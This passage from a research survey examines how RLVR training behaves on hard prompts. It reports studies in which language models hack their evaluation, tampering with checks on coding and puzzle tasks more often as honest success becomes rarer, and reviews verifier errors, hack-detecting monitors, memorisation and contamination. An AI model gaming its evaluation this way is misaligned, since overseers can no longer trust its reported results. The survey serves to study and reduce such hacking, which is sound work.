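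That is well below the model's initial pass rate of at least 44%, but the weighting accounts for much of the gap. The supervised training before reinforcement learning had taught the model to give the wrong answer mainly on the prompts where the verifier accepts it. When the verifier accepted the wrong answer on a quarter of the prompts, those prompts accounted for 68% of the total probability the model gave that answer.

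To check that shared parameters cause the effect, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. Accuracy then stayed at 96% even when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer. It is less certain whether training makes a wrong answer more common or rarer, because at the two highest learning rates with the Adam optimizer, even a wrong answer that only one prompt accepted became more common.

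Fixing a verifier's shared errors can therefore help more than fixing scattered ones. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers for each prompt, one shared across prompts and one specific to that prompt. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the shared error was removed and 90.9% when the same number of scattered errors were removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The main experiments varied how widely an error was shared but not how difficult the prompts were, so the prediction for pass rates near zero depends on the derivation.

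### Hacking during training on hard coding tasks

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, give the most direct evidence that scarce honest success leads to hacking. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The environment deliberately allowed a model to interfere with its own evaluation, although the prompts did not suggest doing so. Both models went through the same three phases in five independent runs:

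1. For about 10 steps, many rollouts tried to hack the evaluation, but most of these attempts failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but they rarely succeeded.
3. After that, hacking returned in a form that worked, and it dominated the rest of training.

The comparison between a and s fits this sequence. The first hacks passed less often than honest attempts, so training discouraged them. Once the models found a reliable hack, training favored it over honest attempts, which succeeded a few percent of the time.

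Two further experiments tested whether the shortage of honest reward made the models return to hacking. In the first, which used easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama solved fewer of them and did go back. In the second, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the cap, the sooner hacking returned in both models. The cap makes honest reward scarcer without changing the problems, but it also slows the models' progress at programming, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of less reward from that of less skill.

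After training, the researchers measured honest performance in an environment that allowed no interference:

| Model | Hack rate where hacking is possible | LeetCode problems solved | Solved after training without the loophole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Learning to hack therefore left the models less able to solve tasks honestly. The newer Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, also ended with hack rates above 75%.

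Using a second language model to look for hacking and penalize it cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate to 31.6%. The best method lowered the reward when the model's internal activity resembled its activity on sentences about taking shortcuts. This cut the hacking rate to 24.9%, and the model solved 12.0% of the problems honestly. As Wu and Tang point out, denying the model access to the evaluation is simpler when possible.

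### Agents that hack more on harder tasks

Fully trained models also hack more when honest work is harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models as agents on multi-step data and programming tasks that offered realistic opportunities to cut corners. Each task had a standard variant and a hard variant with more data, tighter limits and added decoys, but the same loopholes. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones.

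| Model | Hack rate, standard | Hack rate, hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, though some increases are too small to be reliable. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in three puzzle games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, so that software could detect every use of them. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at five difficulty levels, with ten attempts in each setting. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates, but not to zero.

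These tests measure a model's propensity to hack without updating its parameters, so they do not show how reinforcement learning would change that propensity. Difficulty may also not explain the whole increase, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to find a loophole. But if models behave the same way during training, they will try loopholes most often on the prompts where correct solutions are rarest, which makes training more likely to reinforce the loopholes.

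### Inherited or amplified

The strongest evidence against the alarming view comes from ordinary weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks in two ways that differed only in the tests used for the reward. One used the tests published with the tasks, about three for each, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

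Over five runs of 400 steps, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. On held-out tasks, the model trained with weak tests was only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Exploitation of the weak tests showed no clear trend during training. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no increase, although the experiment could have missed a moderate one in one of the models.

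In 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so only programs that failed the extra tests received positive advantage. Some of those programs were acceptable and failed because the extra tests were faulty, but an audit of all 2,821 found that 48% were wrong.

Zhang then sampled the models from before reinforcement learning on 11 tasks with persistent errors. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs as it was after training. This supports the view that the hacks come from pretraining and that reinforcement learning only selects them.

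The study provides little evidence about the hardest tasks, however. On 17 of the 20 held-out tasks with the weakest tests, no sample from the untrained model was correct. Training could not measurably lower performance on those 17 tasks, so the small average gap does not show that weak tests are harmless there.

There is also a theoretical argument for inheritance. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy with the highest penalized reward is

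π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(R(y)/β)

At the optimum, every accepted answer gets the same factor, e^(1/β), so the ratio of false to real passes on a prompt stays the same as in the reference model. Training in small steps with little or no KL penalty may not reach that optimum. Zhang used no KL penalty, so something else must explain the flat share of false positives in that study.

*Wrong the Same Way* suggests that whether a loophole wins depends on how many tasks it works on. Weak tests accept a different wrong program on each task, whereas interfering with the evaluation works on every task. Exploiting weak tests should therefore fall below the acceptance threshold, and interfering with the evaluation should fall above it. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the weighted share on a full-sized language model. It also fits the evidence only loosely, since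 the theory predicts that isolated errors should become rarer, but Zhang found that they persisted.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models inherited hacking from their fine-tuning data and that reinforcement learning amplified it. The models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with its check. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. As is usual, they kept only solutions that passed the check, so the 1.2% that contained hacks stayed in. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution.

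After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to peaks of 80–90%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. A hack can therefore come from earlier training and still need reinforcement learning to become common. This makes it more useful to ask which inherited hacks reinforcement learning will make common than whether models inherit hacks or learn them.

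Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for growth. Let S_H, S_G and S_N be the average scores of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Under exact gradient steps, q grows if

(S_H − S_G) · (S_G − S_N) + q |S_H − S_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks that are already common reinforce themselves. On hard prompts q tends to be high, because real solutions are a small share of the passes. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. If the first term is negative and large enough to outweigh the second, the share of false passes need not grow, even when it is already high.

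A trainer cannot tell from the verifier's marks whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record has the same distribution in both cases, because the update depends only on whether the verifier accepts an answer. A monitor can detect hacking only if it has another source of information about correctness, such as a person who checks a sample of accepted rollouts. Those checks are most useful on hard prompts, where q tends to be high.

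## How scarce successes can turn into memorised answers

A model can earn more reward by memorising the answers to training prompts, without exploiting any verifier error. Its pass rate on those prompts rises, but the improvement does not carry over to reworded versions or new problems. Hard prompts seem especially prone to memorisation because the model may have only one lucky rollout to learn from.

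### The loop around one lucky rollout

Suppose the answer to a problem is 117, and a model reaches it once in 1,000 rollouts through a lucky arithmetic error.

1. One rollout in a group of eight passes, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65.
2. The update makes every token of that rollout more likely after this prompt, including the slip and the final 117.
3. At the next visit to the prompt, usually an epoch later, the model is more likely to write a similar text and pass again.
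4. Each further pass reinforces that text at the expense of other approaches, including sound ones that have not yet succeeded.

If the rollout had used a valid method, the same steps would also have made the model more likely to use that method on similar problems. But the slip doesn't help on any other problem, so the only useful thing the model can retain is the link between this prompt and 117.

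*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the crowding-out in a toy setting with three correct answers. Under GRPO, their combined probability stayed high, but by step 299 nearly all of it had moved to one answer. The model almost never sampled the other two by then, so their probability could not recover. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same feedback for DAPO and for GSPO, another group-based algorithm.

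Language models narrow in the same way. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with many valid solutions and a verifier that identifies which one the model found. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. The model had not trained on these problems, so the drop reflects a general tendency rather than memorised answers.

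A rare success can also become rarer before the model memorises it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when correct answers start out unlikely, training tends to make them even less likely, because the model learns to apply strategies that work on easily solved problems to the others.

### Ten bits and a long wait

Storing an answer takes very little information. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely answers takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the answers to 15,000 prompts would fit into about 19 kilobytes. A correct sample that had a probability of 0.001 also provides about 10 bits, so one success can in principle identify the answer.

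The number of updates needed depends on how far each one moves the model. As an illustration, suppose every update with a pass raises the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), by 30%, and other prompts have no effect. Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 requires the odds to grow 999-fold, which takes ln 999 / ln 1.3, or about 27 such updates.

Those updates can be far apart, because training can reinforce the answer only when the model passes again. The table gives the average number of visits to the prompt, with groups of eight rollouts. In the last column, the trainer stores the first passing rollout and trains on it once at every later visit, each time with the same 30% effect.

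| Starting pass rate | Updates needed to reach 0.5 | Visits with fresh rollouts only | Visits if the first pass is replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 560 | 150 |

Training runs often visit each prompt 4 to 20 times. In 20 visits, only 15% of prompts with a pass rate of 0.001 would produce at least one pass. By this estimate, the loop is a realistic danger for prompts with pass rates nearer 0.1, for very small datasets and for very long runs, but rarely for the hardest prompts in an ordinary run.

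### Replaying stored successes

Replay means keeping passing rollouts and training on them again later. It strengthens the loop because the model can train on a stored rollout again without having to rediscover it. If the rollout is flawed, replay also repeats the flaw, which *ExGRPO* (2025) calls a snowball effect. Among its stored rollouts with correct answers, those that contained program code had sound reasoning less often, so replaying them would reinforce bad reasoning. Those rollouts also had higher entropy, meaning more random token choices, but entropy is an imperfect filter. In one example, a judge found that the high-entropy rollout had the sound reasoning.

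But replay can work well. *RLEP* (2025) collected correct rollouts from an already trained model and mixed a few into each step of a new run. The new run quickly reached the earlier model's best performance and then exceeded it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each distinct solution and replayed all of them equally often. On held-out problems, this raised both accuracy and the variety of solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model found them gave similar overall accuracy but less variety. So replay need not favour the first winner, if the trainer gives each solution equal weight. Their verifier also checks the solution itself, such as a colouring of a graph, which makes replay safer than it is when the verifier sees only a final number.

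### Training success that does not carry over

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH. For the first five epochs, success on these problems and on the MATH-500 test both rose. After that, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while test accuracy stayed near 72%. The later gain fits the definition of memorisation, though it could also include skills too narrow to raise test accuracy.

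Reward was not sparse for most of this training, because the model already passed more than two-thirds of the time. Prompts that it passed seven or eight times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. Chen and colleagues also restricted updates to prompts with a given number of passes, and pass@256 tended to fall more when the model already solved those prompts more often. The damage they measured therefore came mainly from further training on problems the model could already solve.

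In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern, which they call RL overfitting. They trained the same model with the DAPO algorithm on 17,000 problems. Training reward rose for over 700 steps, but accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving around step 140. They attribute this to specialisation and forgetting. Between some pairs of checkpoints, up to 35% of validation problems went from solved to unsolved.

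Some of that forgetting is probably noise. If "solved" means at least one pass in the 32 samples, a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.03 would seem to go from solved to unsolved 23% of the time.

Their remedy is to collect passing rollouts from many checkpoints, fine-tune the original model on the ones from hard problems, and restart reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. Repeated training on rare successes improved generalisation here. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training, and pass@32 was 55.7%, compared with 48.3%.

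Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained a model while discarding, every ten steps, all but the largest component of the accumulated change to its weights. Training reward was much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They infer that much of the extra training reward from ordinary GRPO brings no general skill.

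A rising average reward is weak evidence about hard prompts. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and the reward rose mainly on the easy ones. Chen, He and Zhao's study of unlearnable prompts is a closer match to memorised rare successes, because the reward on some of those prompts jumped late in training as validation accuracy fell.

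### Training on a single problem

Repeated reinforcement on one problem can teach a model more than that problem's answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem, which gave 1,024 rollouts per step. With a well-chosen problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when it was trained on 1,209 problems.

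The model mastered the training problem within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept improving for well over a thousand more. After 1,860 steps of training on one problem, the model had clearly overfitted to it, and its responses mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish. It still scored 74% on MATH-500, with readable solutions.

Once every rollout passes, GRPO's groups provide no learning signal, so the late improvement must come from something else. It appears to come from a bonus for more varied output, because without the bonus accuracy improved little after step 150.

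Wang and colleagues also changed the answer that the verifier accepted for one problem, about wind pressure on a sail:

| Accepted answer | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, which is more precise | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, a wrong answer that the model did not learn to give | 64.4% |

In the last row, accuracy rose by 28 points with practically no reward for any answer. Much of that rise probably reflects better formatting, since this model's measured starting accuracy depends heavily on the prompt and the answer checker. Rewarding the answer 12.8 increased the gain by about ten points. Rewarding 4 reduced it by about seven, so a wrong answer that the model could learn did more harm than one it could not.

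On the sail problem, the untrained model usually got every step right except the final cube root, for which it gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. A passing sample therefore reinforced mostly sound reasoning. In the single-problem runs on a guessable geometry question described earlier, a passing sample could contain no reasoning at all, and test accuracy fell.

Wang and colleagues included two problems on which the model almost never earned a reward, one because its label was wrong and one because it was too difficult. Training on each alone gave MATH-500 scores of 54.0% and 45.0%, while the other 12 problems gave scores between 64.0% and 74.4%. Training on one example often generalises, but these experiments provide little evidence about examples on which the model very rarely succeeds.

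### Rewards that carry no information

Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may come from recalling memorised answers, because Qwen models seem to have encountered many of its problems in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replicated the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500 even when rewards are random or the verifier accepts only a common wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or became worse with the same rewards.

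Rewards assigned by coin toss should produce no learning on average, because they are independent of the rollout and so, like a baseline, add nothing to the expected gradient. Any gain must come from chance or from another part of training, such as clipping.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

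Qwen was then trained on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed its ability.

Contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. From one checkpoint, average accuracy over eight runs rose by 26.8 points from 13.5%. But four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and across 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. This variability may explain why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable gain.

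Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, but without the instruction it never exceeded 23%. There was no problem to memorise, so training must have made existing abilities easier to use, perhaps by improving how the model writes out answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a related explanation, that random rewards with clipping mainly change how random the model's output is.

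### Recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with incorrect rewards, the model assigned increasing probability to MATH-500 answers, but decreasing probability to the questions and answers taken together. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where this would restore the right answers. It worked well up to layers 18–20 and much less well from layer 21. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the result. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this circuit also raised or lowered performance on contaminated tests.

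The intervention is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the gain. The evidence that the gain is entirely recall is weaker, because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and better formatting can cause the same change.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves more than half of MATH-500 before training, so none of these experiments with uninformative rewards depends on rare success. They still matter for hard prompts because a rare correct sample may be a memorised answer.

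### Telling recall from reasoning

Tests for memorisation differ in what they detect. Wu and colleagues' truncated prompts reveal problems that a model saw in pretraining, but they could miss an answer memorised during reinforcement learning, because that stage trains the model to write responses, not to reproduce the question.

Likelihood-based tests check whether a model assigns a text unusually high probability, which suggests it was trained on that text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these tests become unreliable after reinforcement learning. The model trains on its own changing rollouts, so there may be no fixed text whose likelihood would reveal the exposure.

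Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample several responses to a prompt and measure how many edits would turn each one into its nearest neighbour. Responses to training prompts tend to be more alike. In one comparison, 44.9% of training prompts produced at most two distinct reasoning structures, versus 22.5% of unseen prompts.

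A score based on how similar a model's responses to a prompt are can tell a training prompt from an unseen one about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the best likelihood test. Part of that accuracy may reflect difficulty, because for four of the eight models the unseen prompts came largely from hard competitions, where responses probably vary more. Similar responses also don't show that the model has memorised the answer, only that it has trained on the prompt.

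In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) change prompts in controlled ways and measure how the model's internal activity responds. The activity is more sensitive to these changes when the prompt is contaminated, but the test requires access to the model's internals.

The most direct test for memorisation is to change the numbers in a training problem so that the same method still works, then measure the pass rate again. This can need few rollouts even for a prompt that was once very hard. If the trained model passes the original problem nine times in ten but fails all 60 rollouts on the changed version, its pass rate on the changed version is below about 0.05 with 95% confidence, so what it learned has not transferred.

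## Whether training on hard prompts helps or harms

Studies disagree on whether hard prompts make good training data. They should make poor data if the rare passes on them are often guesses, hacks or memorised answers, yet *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) concludes that a trainer who can use only a tenth of the available problems should take the hardest tenth. Other researchers find problems of medium difficulty best, and some find that hard ones teach almost nothing. Much, but not all, of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study calls hard.

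### The hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues ranked problems by how often the model solved them before GRPO training. They sampled five answers per problem for GSM8K and ten for a second task, which asks where seven objects end up after a series of swaps. They then ran GRPO on the hardest 10%, the easiest 10%, the middle 10%, or a random 10%, with the same number of rollouts and updates each time. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

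| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest subset gave the best results in all six comparisons, but its lead over a random subset ranged from 1 to 15 points, and each object-tracking subset had only about 12 problems.

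Pikus and colleagues attribute the result to silent groups. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of groups from the hardest subset contained both passes and failures, against 25% from the middle and 4% from the easiest. Across all their runs, this share statistically explains about two-thirds of the variation in gains. The explanation is plausible, but the 34% figure shows that even the hardest prompts were not very hard, since at a pass rate of 0.01 fewer than 8% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures.

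Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Qwen3-14B rose 39 points, so it started at 61% or lower, which is poor for such a model on school arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 36.5 points from the easiest tenth alone, and it is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from the problems it already solved most often.

The evidence for transfer to harder problems is thin. After training on the hardest subset, Qwen3-4B's pass@8 on a 15-question half of AIME 2025 rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question. The advice also has a practical gap, because measuring success rates requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool. A trainer who wants to save on labelling would need another way to find the hard ones.

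### Where medium or hard problems do worse

*DRIVE* (2025), a report on training models for programming contests, groups 175 problems by the model's accuracy over eight initial rollouts. The middle group improved much faster than the low and high groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that medium problems worked best in mathematics too. But *DRIVE* also reports that learning one hard problem can help with others, and it recommends a second training stage that concentrates on hard problems.

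*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tests GRPO on a controlled task whose easy problems involve only easy decisions and whose hard problems include four difficult decisions. After three epochs, GRPO reached 99.1% test accuracy on the easy problems and 0.0% on the hard ones. Difficulty compounds in tasks like this. If a model gets each of four decisions right one time in ten, it gets all four right one time in 10,000.

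*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest definition of hard: 256 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems alone raised the average pass rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%, and pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%. The starting figures are above zero because the model solved some of the problems when the researchers sampled it again. On AIME 2025, the average pass rate rose only from 48.1% to 49.6%.

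### Definition, model or rollout budget

The studies' labels cover very different problems. The third column gives the highest pass rate consistent with each label at 95% confidence, or the study's threshold if it set one.

| Study | Hard means | Pass rate up to | Result of training on hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pikus and colleagues, main test | Hardest 10%, from 5 or 10 samples | 0.45 after 0 of 5, 0.26 after 0 of 10 | Largest gains |
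| Pikus and colleagues, second test | Below 25% | 0.25 | Better than the rest in most cases |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 0 of 8 | 0.31 | Little or no gain |
| Chen and colleagues | Below 10% | 0.10 | About half the rewarded prompts stay unsolved |
| Qu and colleagues | 0 of 128 | 0.023 | Large gain on those prompts, small gain elsewhere |

The definitions of difficulty overlap, so a problem that counts as hard in one study can count as easy in another. Qu and colleagues call a problem easy if the model solves it about 30% of the time. The model would fail such a problem five times in a row with probability 0.17, so the problem could easily land in the hardest tenth of GSM8K. The "middle" tenth of GSM8K is also relative to the dataset. If a strong model solves most of a dataset, it nearly always solves the median problem, and the problems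 of medium difficulty are in the hardest tenth.

The choice of model therefore also matters. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model, training on the hardest subset beat training on the middle one by only 0.9 points, because mixed groups were common in both. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) argues more generally that a problem's usefulness depends on whether the current model can solve it. This explains most of the disagreement between Pikus and colleagues and those who favour medium difficulty.

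It does not explain Qu and colleagues' gains on problems with an average pass rate of 0.6%. Nor does a larger rollout budget, since the team trained with only eight rollouts per problem. However, they allowed 16,384 tokens per rollout and returned to the same 256 problems many times.

Larger groups seem to help on hard data in some settings. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) argues that they promote broader exploration on hard data but can lower pass@k on easy data by polarizing the model. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, so its average pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes it always solve one and never solve the other, its average pass rate is still 50%, but its average pass@8 falls to 50%.

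### Hard prompts that receive reward and stay unsolved

Chen and colleagues report that models fail to improve on many hard prompts even after producing correct samples for them during training. They trained three models with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked the problems with an initial success rate below 10%. They counted a problem as unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but the final model still solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 samples.

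| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | Never rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

They repeated each run three times. The first two columns include only problems that got the same label every time, and the last includes those that went without reward in any run, so the rows do not add up to 100%. Of the consistently learnable or unlearnable problems, 41–54% were unlearnable.

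Having too few passes does not fully explain why the unlearnable prompts improved less. Chen and colleagues tested this by drawing 32 rollouts per prompt and training on eight of them, always one pass and seven failures. If the 32 contained no pass, they reused an earlier one, up to twice. Learnable prompts then improved more slowly, so the number of passes does matter, but they still improved more than the unlearnable ones.

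Two stronger interventions also failed on the unlearnable problems. Training on those problems alone, with groups of 64 samples, did not meaningfully improve the average reward over many epochs. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 800 correct solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-7B, including 200 for unlearnable problems. The pass rate rose on the learnable and easy problems but barely changed on the unlearnable ones.

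The distillation test is the most informative of these. The model did not learn even when given solutions, which suggests that it lacks something these problems require. But there were only 200 solutions, and a larger model might learn from the same examples where one with 0.5 billion parameters fails.

Clipping and the KL penalty do not explain the failures either. Clipping affected learnable and unlearnable prompts about equally, and loosening it or removing the KL penalty changed little.

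Chen and colleagues think the cause is how the model represents these problems. For 100 problems of each kind, they sampled 1,000 rollouts from the untrained model and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different problems, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Easy problems had very similar gradients, while an unlearnable problem's gradient was unlike that of any other problem, including other unlearnable ones. Training on the rest of the dataset would therefore do little to help the model solve an unlearnable problem.

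The correct answers to these problems also contained worse reasoning, according to GPT-5-mini, which scored them from 0 to 5. For example, one problem asks for the volume of a region. The model mistook the region for a square, computed an area of 256, and multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8 to get 32, which is the correct volume. During training, the reasoning improved on learnable problems but stayed poor on many unlearnable ones.

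When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 break the unlearnable problems into subproblems, the model being trained learned the subproblems well but hardly improved on the originals. Training on the other problems first did not help, and validation accuracy fell when the unlearnable ones were added.

### Slow rather than unlearnable

Chakma and colleagues re-examined the claim with Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that "unlearnable" is too strong. On the prompts Chen and colleagues labelled unlearnable, reward rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 points on the learnable prompts and 38.0 on the easy ones. After 120 steps, the average pass rate on the unlearnable prompts had risen by 12 to 13 points in every run, putting it above the 10% limit in the original definition. They used a shorter token limit than the original scripts, so the two experiments are not identical.

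Which prompts are labeled unlearnable depends heavily on the rule for combining runs. From the same 292 candidate prompts and five runs, the original rule selected 74 unlearnable prompts, while a slightly different rule selected 228. The original rule keeps a prompt only if it fails the threshold in every run and receives some reward in every run. This is a problem because, as a trainer adds runs, the first condition leaves mostly prompts that the model never solves, and the second removes them.

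Uneven sampling also explains part of the difference in gradient similarity between easy and unlearnable prompts. The unlearnable prompts had a median of eight correct rollouts, compared with 65 for the easy ones, and a gradient averaged over fewer rollouts is noisier and therefore less similar to other gradients. Gradients of easy prompts were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable prompts, but the ratio fell to 1.54 when Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct rollouts for every prompt. However, only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had at least 11, and these were probably the easiest ones.

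Scarcity explains only some of the slow learning on unlearnable prompts. These prompts each produced an average of 2.1 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable prompts. They improved 38% as fast as learnable prompts overall, and still only 55% as fast per mixed group. Of the 156 unlearnable prompts, 35 had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. The rewarded answers may have contained too little sound reasoning to learn from, but Chakma and colleagues leave this open because they did not store the answers.

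### How many successes a skill needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how much success RL training needs in a fully controlled setting. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers could set how often the pretraining data showed that switch.

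Reinforcement learning taught the switch when it was common enough, but when it was rare, training reduced its probability by a further quarter to a half, because the key kept earning reward. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules and 53 learned to switch for all nine.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn the skill was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. The chance of learning it was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. The number of successful attempts was a worse predictor because a second success in the same group added little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. When runs with groups of 256 visited the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, 10 of 10 succeeded.

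With four or eight times as many training attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original number. The threshold of 35 is specific to this world, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. As an illustration, though, a skill that succeeds in 1% of rollouts needs about 450 groups of eight to produce 35 successes.

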